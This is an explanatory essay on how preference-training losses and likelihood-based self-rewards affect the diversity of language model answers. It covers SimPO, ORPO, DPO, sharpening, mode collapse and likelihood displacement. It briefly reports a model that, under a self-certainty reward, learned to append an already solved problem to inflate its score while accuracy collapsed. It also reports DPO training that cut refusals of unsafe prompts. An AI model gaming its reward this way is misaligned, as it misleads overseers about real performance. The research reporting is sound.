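| SimPO | β × log-likelihood per token | No | Yes | None |
| ORPO | Log-odds of the mean token probability | No | Yes | On chosen responses |
| SLiC-HF | Log-likelihood | No | No | On example answers or best samples |
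| CPO | β × log-likelihood | No | No | On chosen responses |

### Why match the score to generation?

Meng and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping the reference model. The first was efficiency, since SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. The second was a mismatch between training and use. DPO scores a response relative to the reference model, but the trained model writes answers without it. They say the metric that guides generation is approximately the average log-likelihood, which beam search commonly uses to rank candidates.

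Suppose the two sourdough replies are equally long and an annotator prefers the specific one. Before DPO training, the generic reply has a log-probability of −0.8 nats per token and the specific one has −1.4. Training might move them to −0.9 and −1.2. DPO's score now ranks the replies correctly, because the specific one has become more probable and the generic one less, but the generic reply is still the more probable of the two.

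Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored responses. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower length-normalised likelihood than the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also says SimPO's score is meant to make the rankings by score and by likelihood agree. If DPO correctly ranks a specific reply above a generic one that is more likely per token, SimPO penalises the generic reply more than DPO does. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the specific reply would need to lead by 0.5 nats per token to meet SimPO's margin.

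This rationale fits beam search better than chat. In their tests, Meng and colleagues sampled answers at random for one benchmark and used greedy search for another, and neither procedure ranks complete answers by average likelihood. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) found that giving better responses a higher likelihood doesn't necessarily improve performance and can harm it. A slightly lower likelihood tended to make output more diverse.

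SimPO still did better than DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' main setups on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. With a model built on Mistral-7B, the length-corrected win rate was 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but weaker evidence that it works because its score matches generation. The score still matches generation without the margin γ, yet setting γ to zero reduced the win rate to 16.8%, so the margin accounts for most of the advantage. Removing length normalisation reduced the win rate to 11.9%, below DPO.

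### What happens when the favourite loses?

In a preference loss, the label determines which response goes up, and the score determines only by how much. Liao and colleagues' worry about boilerplate would be justified if training instead reinforced whatever scored highest.

Elo chess ratings work the same way. Players' ratings predict their chance of winning, and each result changes the ratings in proportion to the error in that prediction. A favourite therefore gains few points for a win and loses many for a defeat. Under a reference-free loss, the generic response is like the favourite because it starts with the higher likelihood, so the loss makes a small update when that response is preferred and a large one when it is rejected.

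The derivation is short. Let Δ be β times the chosen response's lead in length-normalised likelihood:

Δ = β [ log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻| ]

The SimPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(Δ − γ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so raising Δ slightly lowers the loss at the rate

σ(γ − Δ)

The gradient weight determines how strongly a training step raises the chosen response's length-normalised likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. Because the weight is always positive, a high likelihood for the rejected response can make the loss lower that likelihood more strongly but can never make the loss raise it.

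This example uses the same starting likelihoods as before, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the values Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B after their own fine-tuning. If the annotator chose the specific reply, Δ is 2 × (−1.4 + 0.8) = −1.2, and the weight is σ(2.2), or about 0.90. If the annotator chose the generic reply, Δ is +1.2, and the weight is σ(−0.2), or about 0.45. SimPO therefore pushes twice as hard when the generic reply lost.

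At the start of training, DPO gives a pair the same weight whichever reply the annotator chose. The model and its reference model are identical at that point, so both log-ratios are zero and the weight is σ(0) = 0.5. Liao and colleagues describe the reference model as a separate margin for each pair. This margin equals the chosen reply's initial lead in log-likelihood over the rejected reply, so only changes from that lead affect the loss.

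The same calculation works for the other losses. The table assumes two 20-token replies, a β of 0.1 for CPO and a margin of 1 nat for SLiC-HF. It covers only the part of each loss that compares the two replies.

| Loss | Weight if the specific reply won | Weight if the generic reply won |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SimPO | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| ORPO | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| CPO | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| SLiC-HF | 1 | 0 |

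All four reference-free losses push harder when the generic reply lost. SLiC-HF is the extreme case, because its comparison term ignores any pair that the model already ranks correctly by a sufficient margin. ORPO multiplies its weight by a further factor, 1/(1 − P), for each response. (Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when P is low, but it is in fact larger when P is high, so it adds to the push against a probable loser.)

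The weights can be compared within a row but not between rows. Meng and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, whose score is an average over tokens and therefore much smaller than a sum. For a response of 40 tokens, SimPO's weight of 0.90 with β = 2 gives a push of 2 × 0.90/40 = 0.045 on each token's log-probability. DPO with β = 0.1 gives 0.05, so SimPO's higher weight doesn't mean it changes the model more.

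This derivation covers only the first training step and is not an experimental result. The weights change as training proceeds: once the specific reply leads by a Δ of 3, for instance, its weight under SimPO falls to 0.12. Each step also changes parameters that affect every other response. The gap between two responses can widen while both lose probability (likelihood displacement). The weight doesn't show where that probability goes, and some of it could go to a stock phrase that appears in none of the pairs.

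It is harder to predict where training will end up with SimPO than with DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible because it has no reference model. Meng and colleagues made a single pass through the data with a low learning rate and found that the model stayed reasonably close to its starting point. They acknowledge that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

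The weight also depends on all of log p(y|x), and the response prior is only one part of that, so the derivation doesn't single out generic responses. "The dough needed a longer rise" is a typical reply to the sourdough question and might also start at −0.8. If it lost, SimPO would push it down as hard as the stock phrase. Reference-free losses therefore push down probable rejected replies of every kind, and generic replies only when they meet both conditions.

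### When labels favour generic answers

If annotators always chose the generic reply, every loss in the table would raise its likelihood relative to the specific one, except that SLiC-HF's comparison term would stop doing so once the generic reply's lead was large enough. If instead many annotators compare the two sourdough replies and a fraction q of them choose the generic one, SimPO's first step pushes toward the generic reply with strength 0.45q and away from it with strength 0.90(1 − q). The two pushes cancel when q is two thirds.

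In DPO's first step, opposing preferences cancel when annotators are evenly split. If 60% of them prefer the generic reply, DPO's first step widens that reply's lead, while SimPO's narrows it. So when the generic reply starts out ahead, the algebra of the first step counts against the hypothesis that preference training on raw likelihood pushes models toward generic answers.

The threshold depends on the margin γ. With γ = 0 it would be 77%, the share of annotators that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a lead of 1.2. Training would then raise the likelihood of the generic reply further only if a larger share preferred it. With γ = 1.6, which Meng and colleagues used for their Mistral base model, the threshold is 61%. A very large margin brings it close to 50%, because both weights approach 1 and the starting likelihoods stop mattering.

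The annotator is often a model. When they started from an instruction-tuned model, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. If such a ranking model favored stock answers, SimPO would learn to produce them, but so would DPO, and at a lower threshold. The cause would be the ranking model's bias rather than the use of likelihood in the loss.

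### When the loss also rewards imitation

ORPO, CPO and SLiC-HF add a term that raises the likelihood of some responses without comparing them to others. In ORPO, this term is by far the larger part of the loss. In the sourdough example with λ = 0.1, if annotators prefer the specific reply, the loss raises its length-normalised likelihood with a total strength of 1.09 and lowers the generic reply's with a strength of 0.13. If they prefer the generic reply, the loss raises that reply's likelihood with a strength of 1.05 and lowers the specific reply's with a strength of 0.04. ORPO therefore comes close to simply imitating whatever the annotators chose.

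ORPO's imitation term removes most of the resistance to widening a generic reply's lead. If the two replies' likelihoods are about equally easy to change, ORPO's first step starts to widen that lead once about 53% of annotators prefer the generic reply, compared with 67% under SimPO. The threshold is lower because the imitation term gives the winning reply the same weight whether or not the model already scored it higher.

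Imitation also affects boilerplate inside longer answers. Suppose that both responses in a pair open with "That's a great question" and then differ. The opening's tokens have the same probabilities in both responses, so they cancel in a loss that only subtracts one log-likelihood from the other, as DPO does, and the loss neither raises nor lowers the opening's probability. SimPO divides each log-likelihood by the response's length, so the opening doesn't fully cancel when the lengths differ. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the opening is weighted by 1/200 in the chosen response and 1/100 in the rejected one, so the training step lowers its probability. If the chosen response is shorter, the step raises it.

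An imitation term includes no rejected response to cancel the increase, so it raises the likelihood of the opening every time it appears in a chosen response. Hong and colleagues observed a broader version of this effect when they trained OPT-350M, a small language model, only to imitate the chosen responses in a set of human preferences about assistant replies. The likelihood of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones. ORPO includes a comparison term to counter this.

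Imitation moves the probability of an opening toward its rate in the chosen responses, and no further. If 5% of chosen responses begin with a stock phrase and the model already uses it 10% of the time, imitation makes the phrase rarer. So imitation pushes toward generic text only where the chosen responses are more generic than the model's own.

Hong and colleagues also provide a rare direct comparison of diversity across prompts. They sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval questions from models trained with ORPO and with DPO. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Lower values mean more varied answers.

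| Model and method | Similarity for the same prompt | Similarity across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

With both base models, ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike, but its answers to different prompts were less alike. Hong and colleagues inferred that ORPO's answers were more specific to the instruction. If a reference-free loss drove models toward boilerplate, we would expect answers to different prompts to be more alike.

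The comparison is still a weak test. The DPO models had a separate fine-tuning stage and three passes of preference training, whereas ORPO does everything in one stage, so the loss was not the only difference. The DPO models also performed poorly. Hong and colleagues report that their Llama-2 model trained with DPO produced output they could not evaluate on AlpacaEval, and the Phi-2 version won only 0.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 6.4% for ORPO. A badly trained model may give similar answers to different questions for reasons unrelated to its reference model.

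### When length changes the score

A preference loss on summed log-likelihood, without length normalisation, should push a model toward longer answers, and perhaps away from stock phrases. Summed likelihood strongly favours short responses, so the gradient weight is large when the long response wins and small when the short one does. Suppose two responses average −1 nat per token, one with 100 tokens and the other with 200. With β = 0.1 and no margin, the short response leads by 10 after scaling by β. If the long response won, the weight is almost exactly 1. If the short one won, the weight is less than 0.0001, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Over many such pairs, nearly all of the gradient comes from those that the long response won.

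An experiment by Meng and colleagues can be compared with the algebra. They trained SimPO with and without length normalisation on the same preference data. Removing the normalisation made answers longer in most cases and led to long, repetitive passages. The model also still ranked pairs wrongly when the chosen response was the shorter one, as expected if those pairs had received almost no weight. This supports the general principle that a preference loss pushes against what its score initially favours. However, the evidence is about length, and the much smaller lead of a generic response may not have an equally visible effect.

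Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained SLiC-HF directly on human comparisons of summaries. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never converged to a stable length. The version they selected averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for the fine-tuned model it started from. They suspected that the cause was the training data, which contained summaries written by other models. Training on the model's own ranked samples did converge, but those summaries still averaged about 38 words, so the annotators' preference for longer summaries may also have contributed.

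Dividing log-likelihood by length removes the large advantage of short responses but may create a smaller one for long responses. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) conjecture that text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, because a writer who has committed to a line of thought has fewer ways to continue. Longer responses would then have a higher average log-likelihood per token, and their measurements on UltraFeedback show this trend for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

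Gupta and colleagues argue that the trend gives the model a shortcut. The loss falls when a rejected response gets a lower score, and one way to lower the score is to cut off the more predictable tokens at the end. Take a rejected response of 200 tokens in which the first 50 average −1.4 nats and the other 150 average −0.8, for an overall average of −0.95. If it stopped after 50 tokens, its average would be −1.4, and with β = 2 its score would drop from −1.9 to −2.8. The loss would improve without the model learning what was wrong with the response. They call this the URSLA shortcut, short for "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion".

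Their proof multiplies two slopes. The loss rises as the rejected response becomes easier to predict, and the response becomes easier to predict as it gets longer, so the loss rises with the length of the rejected response. The second slope is their conjecture. They assert it only for some coherent responses, but the proof applies it to every rejected response. They acknowledge that the conjecture can fail for incoherent text, unfamiliar subjects or adversarial prompts.

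Another difficulty is that training cannot shorten the rejected responses in a fixed dataset. It can only change their probabilities, for example by making the model more likely to stop at a point where a rejected response continued. The argument is more direct when the model writes new responses between rounds of training, because a habit of stopping early would then show up in the next set of pairs. The gradient weight suggests the same tendency without this difficulty. If long responses start with higher average log-probabilities per token, SimPO gives the most weight to pairs in which the long response was rejected.

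To block the shortcut, Gupta and colleagues penalise the probability of the token that ends a response whenever the response is shorter than the longest one for the same prompt. Stronger penalties produced longer answers, and a moderate penalty gave the best win rates. Penalising the end token is therefore an effective way to control length, but it would lengthen answers whether or not the shortcut had shortened them.

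Ending an answer early could make it more generic if it stopped after a stock opening and before any specific advice. But SimPO doesn't generally produce short answers. In Meng and colleagues' tests with the Mistral base model, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's and about twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, they were less than 1% shorter than DPO's. If the shortcut of ending early operates in these models, other influences on length outweigh it.

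## What happens when a model's own likelihood is the reward?

When a model's own likelihood is the reward, the responses it already assigns high probability get the highest reward, and training makes them more probable still. This setup has no judge to reject generic replies. In a preference loss, a generic reply becomes less probable relative to the preferred response whenever the judge rejects it.

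### The sharpening exponent

Suppose the reward in the standard KL-penalised objective combines a measure of quality, r_true, with a bonus for responses that the reference model finds probable:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

The number α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β), and the bonus contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Leaving out the constant Z(x), the result is:

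π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^κ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with κ = 1 + α/β

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) derive the case with α = 1 and no outside reward in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where κ is 1 + 1/β. Human or model judges can also introduce a likelihood bonus unintentionally if they favour typical text.

If one of two equally good answers is twice as probable as the other under the reference model, training without the bonus leaves the odds at 2 to 1. With α/β = 1, κ is 2 and the odds become 4 to 1. With α/β = 5, κ is 6 and the odds become 64 to 1.

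A better answer can still become more probable than one that started out ahead of it, but it must be better by a larger margin. To become as probable as the generic reply, the specific sourdough reply now needs a reward advantage of 1.39(α + β) instead of 1.39β. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, that is 0.83 instead of 0.14. Lowering β no longer brings the required advantage close to zero, because the 1.39α term remains.

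The exponent favours typical responses, which need not be generic, because it acts on each prompt separately and magnifies a response's fit to the prompt as much as its prior. A stock phrase benefits if it is the most probable single response, as in the example with a hundred pieces of sourdough advice. There the reference model gave advice 25 times as often as the stock phrase. At κ = 2 the ratio falls to about 6, and at κ = 6 the stock phrase is 41 times as likely as all the advice together.

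This assumes that a frozen model supplies the bonus. Many methods compute it from the model being trained, so the reward changes as the model does. If each round of training reached the optimum for the current reward, the exponent would go from κ to 1 + (α/β)κ. With α/β = 0.5, it would rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and level off at 2. With α/β = 1, it would rise from 1 to 2 to 3 and keep growing without limit, concentrating all the probability on the most probable response.

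### When sharpening helps

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that moves a model toward responses that score higher on a measure of its own certainty. They wanted to explain how a model can improve by training on its own output, which adds no new information. Their explanation is that calculating the likelihood of a given response is computationally easy, but finding the most probable response can require an impractical search. A model may therefore seldom produce the right answer even when it gives that answer a higher likelihood than any other, and sharpening addresses this by doing the search once, during training.

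Rewarding a model for likelihood helps only if its probable answers tend to be right. To test this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question from seven models on six sets of mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept the response with the highest log-likelihood. This method beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy search for many of them. They then trained a small model, Phi3.5-Mini, on its own most probable responses. Compared with greedy search on the original model, its accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics but by only 2% on grade-school problems.

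Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because the most probable response was often short and left out reasoning steps the model needed.

The main argument for sharpening does not apply to open-ended questions, because they have no single right answer for probability to concentrate on. The difficulty of finding the most probable response offers some protection against generic answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of that response. A few dozen samples are unlikely to include the most probable wording of an essay, though a short stock reply is much easier to find.

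### Rewarding confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained models using a measure called self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. It is high when a few tokens have most of the probability at each step, even if the response contains a less likely token. It therefore rewards confidence, which is close to likelihood but not identical.

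Their method, Intuitor, samples seven responses to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They applied it to 7,500 competition mathematics problems. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a reward for the correct answer, and with a reward for matching the most common answer in the group. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, in percent:

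| Reward | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 7.1 |

Self-certainty did almost as well as supervised training on mathematics and better on code. The responses also grew longer and contained more reasoning. The last column gives a length-corrected win rate, with GPT-4.1 as judge. It is a rare check on open-ended answers and shows no sign of harm, but it is weak evidence against blandness. The base models followed chat instructions poorly, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. A win rate also doesn't measure how similar answers to different questions are, and all the training prompts in these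 runs were mathematics problems.

Training was less stable when a frozen copy of the base model computed the score. After about 100 steps, the model learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its self-certainty while accuracy collapsed. This padding could follow almost any question, but it is not really the bland remark that the hypothesis predicts. In the same test, scoring with the model in training avoided this failure.

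### How the gains end

Results are less favourable with longer training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that need no labels, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Two of the rewards were the raw probability of the response and its length-normalised likelihood, so the study directly tested likelihood alone as the reward. Performance under all five rewards rose at first and later fell.

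Rewarding raw probability led to overly brief answers. Rewarding length-normalised likelihood led to repetitive text, since a phrase that has already occurred is easy to predict. Rewarding low entropy, meaning concentrated next-token probabilities, also led to repetitive text. Training declined more gradually when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting. Even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

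This brevity is the opposite of what happened with SimPO, where removing length normalisation mostly made answers longer. When a score that favours short responses is the reward, it pushes the model toward them. Short or repetitive answers are not necessarily generic, though, since a repetitive solution may keep repeating the numbers from its own problem.

A penalty for moving away from the reference model, with β = 0.005, delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that training oscillated between the reward and the penalty. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was far too weak to matter, since under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward of 1 at that β multiplies an answer's odds by e²⁰⁰.

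Majority voting rewards every response whose final answer matches the most common one in the group. He et al. prove that if the most common answer never changes, it ends up with all the probability. Responses that reach this answer keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so in theory voting reduces the variety of answers without reducing the variety of reasoning that leads to the majority answer. In a test on four problems, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

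The benefit of using a model's own likelihood as the reward depends on whether the model's initial preference was right. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with length-normalised likelihood as the reward. The greedy-search answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

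### One answer for every problem

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, observed a more extreme collapse. They counted the different final answers that models gave while training on mathematics problems with voting-based rewards. The count fell along with accuracy, until the model gave the same final answer across entire batches of problems. This is the clearest case of a generic response in this research, because the answer no longer depended on the question.

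Sharpening on each problem separately cannot explain this, because the model would settle on the majority answer for each problem. The number of problems also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on up to 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more consistently failed.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both observations with a simple model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another, which might represent an overall preference for a certain number or format. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore makes each one settle on its own answer more slowly, but doesn't slow the growth of the shared preference. If that preference becomes strong enough before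 the answers settle, it overrides them all.

In simulations, collapse occurred once λ²NG exceeded about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared influence, N is the number of problems, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If each problem has two possible answers and the model initially gives its preferred one a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51. The threshold is then about 500 problems with λ = 0.1 and about 130 with λ = 0.2. If the initial probability is above 79%, this simplified analysis predicts no collapse for any number of problems. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. No one has yet run the same test on a large language model.

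Even this collapse only partly supports the hypothesis, which predicts movement toward responses that were already common before training. In Ding's model, sampling noise or a slight initial imbalance can decide which answer dominates, so that answer need not have been common before training. Ye and colleagues' count of distinct answers doesn't show how common the remaining answer was at the start.

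The result also doesn't carry over directly to chat, because voting needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack a suitable criterion. A likelihood reward could plausibly cause a similar instability in chat, since responses to many prompts could share stock openings and fixed formats. Testing this would require training on open-ended prompts and measuring diversity across prompts, but these experiments used mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers.

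Two studies tried to keep models from converging on a single answer. Ye and colleagues still rewarded agreement but applied updates only to the reasoning and formatting tokens, so training didn't directly change the probabilities of the final-answer tokens. Training remained stable, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers and 41.4% for the best checkpoint of ordinary majority voting. Ding instead added a bonus for varied answers across a batch, which is one component of a mutual-information reward. In the small Transformer, this prevented a single answer from taking over, but another collective failure followed and accuracy still suffered.

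### Outside rewards can narrow answers too

A loss of variety doesn't by itself implicate likelihood as the reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training with an ordinary outside reward and find that the log-odds of two outcomes change at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, wrong answers have the remaining 0.4, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, so the rate is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, and the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although the two are equally good.

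Sinha and colleagues say that this holds regardless of any KL penalty. That is hard to reconcile with the exact solution of the standard objective, which keeps equally rewarded answers at their original odds of 2 to 1. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives a more consistent account. A reward for correctness alone doesn't favour one correct solution over another, but common solutions appear in more samples and so receive more reinforcement, while rare ones eventually stop appearing. Better sampling could in principle prevent this narrowing, but not when likelihood is part of the reward, because the optimum itself then favours common answers by more than their original odds.

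## Do generic answers gain probability during preference training?

A preference loss can fall steadily while the responses that annotators chose become less probable. The probability those responses lose must go to other responses. If much of it went to generic answers, preference training could make a model's output more generic even if no annotator preferred a generic answer. The algebra of the first training step cannot show whether this happens.

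### How both responses can lose probability

Losses such as DPO and SimPO depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose both sourdough replies are 20 tokens long and the annotator prefers the specific one. Before training, the specific reply has a log-likelihood of −28 nats and the generic one has −16. Training might move them to −20 and −28, or to −38 and −46. The specific reply leads by 8 nats in both cases, so the loss is the same, but in the second case that reply is about 22,000 times less probable than before training.

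Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They also suggest why the likelihoods tend to fall. After fine-tuning, a model gives both responses far higher likelihoods than it gives meaningless text, and further changes to its parameters can easily lower them. Once the chosen response leads the rejected one by enough, the gradient weight is close to zero, so training does little to raise either likelihood again.

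In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to the fall in the probability of chosen responses, and showed that training on a single prompt is enough to cause it. They trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using DPO, on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The preferred token lost at least 21 percentage points of probability in every run. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but variants with the same meaning, such as "yes", gained probability. When it learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

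To choose its next token, a model first computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The output layer then compares this list with a stored vector for each token. Training on a preference pair favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are near-synonyms, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and training can favour an unrelated or opposite word that lies in the remaining direction.

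For longer responses, the same analysis predicts that displacement is worst when the chosen and rejected responses have similar hidden states, and Razin and colleagues confirmed this on two preference datasets. In a test with unsafe prompts, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more often cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals such as "I can't help with that" are among the most generic replies an assistant gives because they fit almost any request, so in this case displacement moved probability away from generic text.

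Razin and colleagues left open where the probability goes in general. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose that it disperses at random over responses that appear in none of the pairs. They illustrate this mainly with a tiny network that has four prompts and ten possible responses, of which four appear as chosen, four as rejected and two not at all. Late in training, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, while the two unseen responses, which had started with only about 4% between them, gained it. The effect was milder when the network already produced the training responses often. With only two unseen responses, the experiment can't show whether common responses gain more probability than rare ones.

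### Squeezing

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) give the account closest to the hypothesis. They argue that lowering a rejected token's probability shifts probability to whichever token was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

This effect comes from the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores for the next token, called logits, into probabilities. A training step that lowers one token's log-probability lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. Tokens that were already probable therefore gain the most. Suppose the model has written "Your starter was too", and the rejected response continues with "salty". The table shows the effect of one large step applied directly to the logits.

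| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 60% | +0.60 | 68.3% |
| cold | 30% | +0.30 | 25.3% |
| young | 9% | +0.09 | 6.2% |
| salty (rejected) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

"Salty" could lose at most one percentage point of probability, but "weak" gained more than eight. Most of that gain came from "cold" and "young", two reasonable continuations that no annotator had rejected. This is why squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already improbable, which is often the case when other models or people wrote the training data.

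Squeezing resembles the hypothesis, which also predicts that training adds probability to what was already common. But "weak" is a typical continuation for this prompt, and squeezing would favour it whether or not it was common after other prompts. Squeezing helps a generic reply only if that reply is also the model's most probable reply to the prompt and isn't the one being pushed down. If the annotator had rejected "weak" in the example, its probability would have fallen to 44%, and "cold" would have gained the most. Squeezing also comes from the softmax and from pushing down rejected responses, both of which DPO shares with SimPO, so even a large squeezing effect would not show that scoring by raw likelihood makes answers generic.

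Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference examples and tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected responses and paraphrases of both. During DPO, every kind became less probable except a sequence made of the model's most probable next token at each point in the chosen response. The average log-likelihood of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a bigger rise than that of the chosen responses during supervised fine-tuning (from −130 to −90).

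This is good evidence that the models' next-token probabilities became more concentrated, but weaker evidence about which tokens gained probability, because Ren and Sutherland picked the most probable token afresh at each checkpoint. The figure would also rise if a token the model had once ranked low became dominant. The sequence is also not an answer the model would write, since each token continues the annotators' text rather than the model's own earlier tokens.

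Ren and Sutherland also report a finding that is closer to a rise in genericness. Before any preference training began, supervised fine-tuning by imitation made the chosen answer to one training question more probable after other training questions too. They suggest that a fine-tuned model may therefore answer one question with phrases it learned from another.

To reduce squeezing, they fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected responses less improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those from the usual pipeline in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the usual pipeline. This suggests that squeezing harms quality somewhat, though the judges didn't assess blandness separately.

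### Does squeezing decide what the trained model writes?

The squeezing argument describes a single update, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn against extending it to a whole training run in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took the answers a model gave after DPO and calculated, at each of several earlier checkpoints, whether the push toward chosen responses and the push against rejected responses each made those answers more probable. If squeezing determined the final answers, the push against rejected responses should have made them more probable.

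For new prompts like those in the training data, the push against rejected responses did not clearly lead toward the final answers. Most of the movement toward them came from the push toward chosen responses. For prompts from a different dataset of helpfulness questions, the push against rejected responses led away from the final answers at first and toward them only later in training. When Wang and colleagues trained models only to avoid certain responses, the push led steadily toward the final answers. Squeezing therefore seems to occur when this push acts alone, but it is not the main force shaping answers in ordinary DPO. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters in the DPO tests.

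*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant share of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. The harm is clearest in tasks where few responses are correct, such as mathematics and reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at both.

### Lower likelihood went with more varied answers

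If the lost probability went to stock phrases, answers to different prompts should become more alike as the chosen responses lost likelihood. Shi and colleagues measured both the similarity of answers and the likelihood of chosen responses, in models larger than most in this research. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, a hinge loss based on SLiC-HF, and IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They tried six settings of each loss. Each run made one pass through either 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback or a private set of more than 100,000. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other assistants.

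The best answers came from models that gave the held-out chosen responses a middling likelihood. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with 24% less error for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger. Any such curve fits at least as well as a line, so the shape is less certain than the finding that higher likelihood did not reliably improve answers. Answer length did not correlate significantly with likelihood, but higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts on two sets of trivia questions.

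Shi and colleagues measured diversity across prompts by counting distinct sequences of one to five tokens in all the answers, correcting for length. Under each loss, the settings that gave chosen responses the lowest likelihood tended to produce the most varied answers. A drift toward stock phrases would have made those answers less varied.

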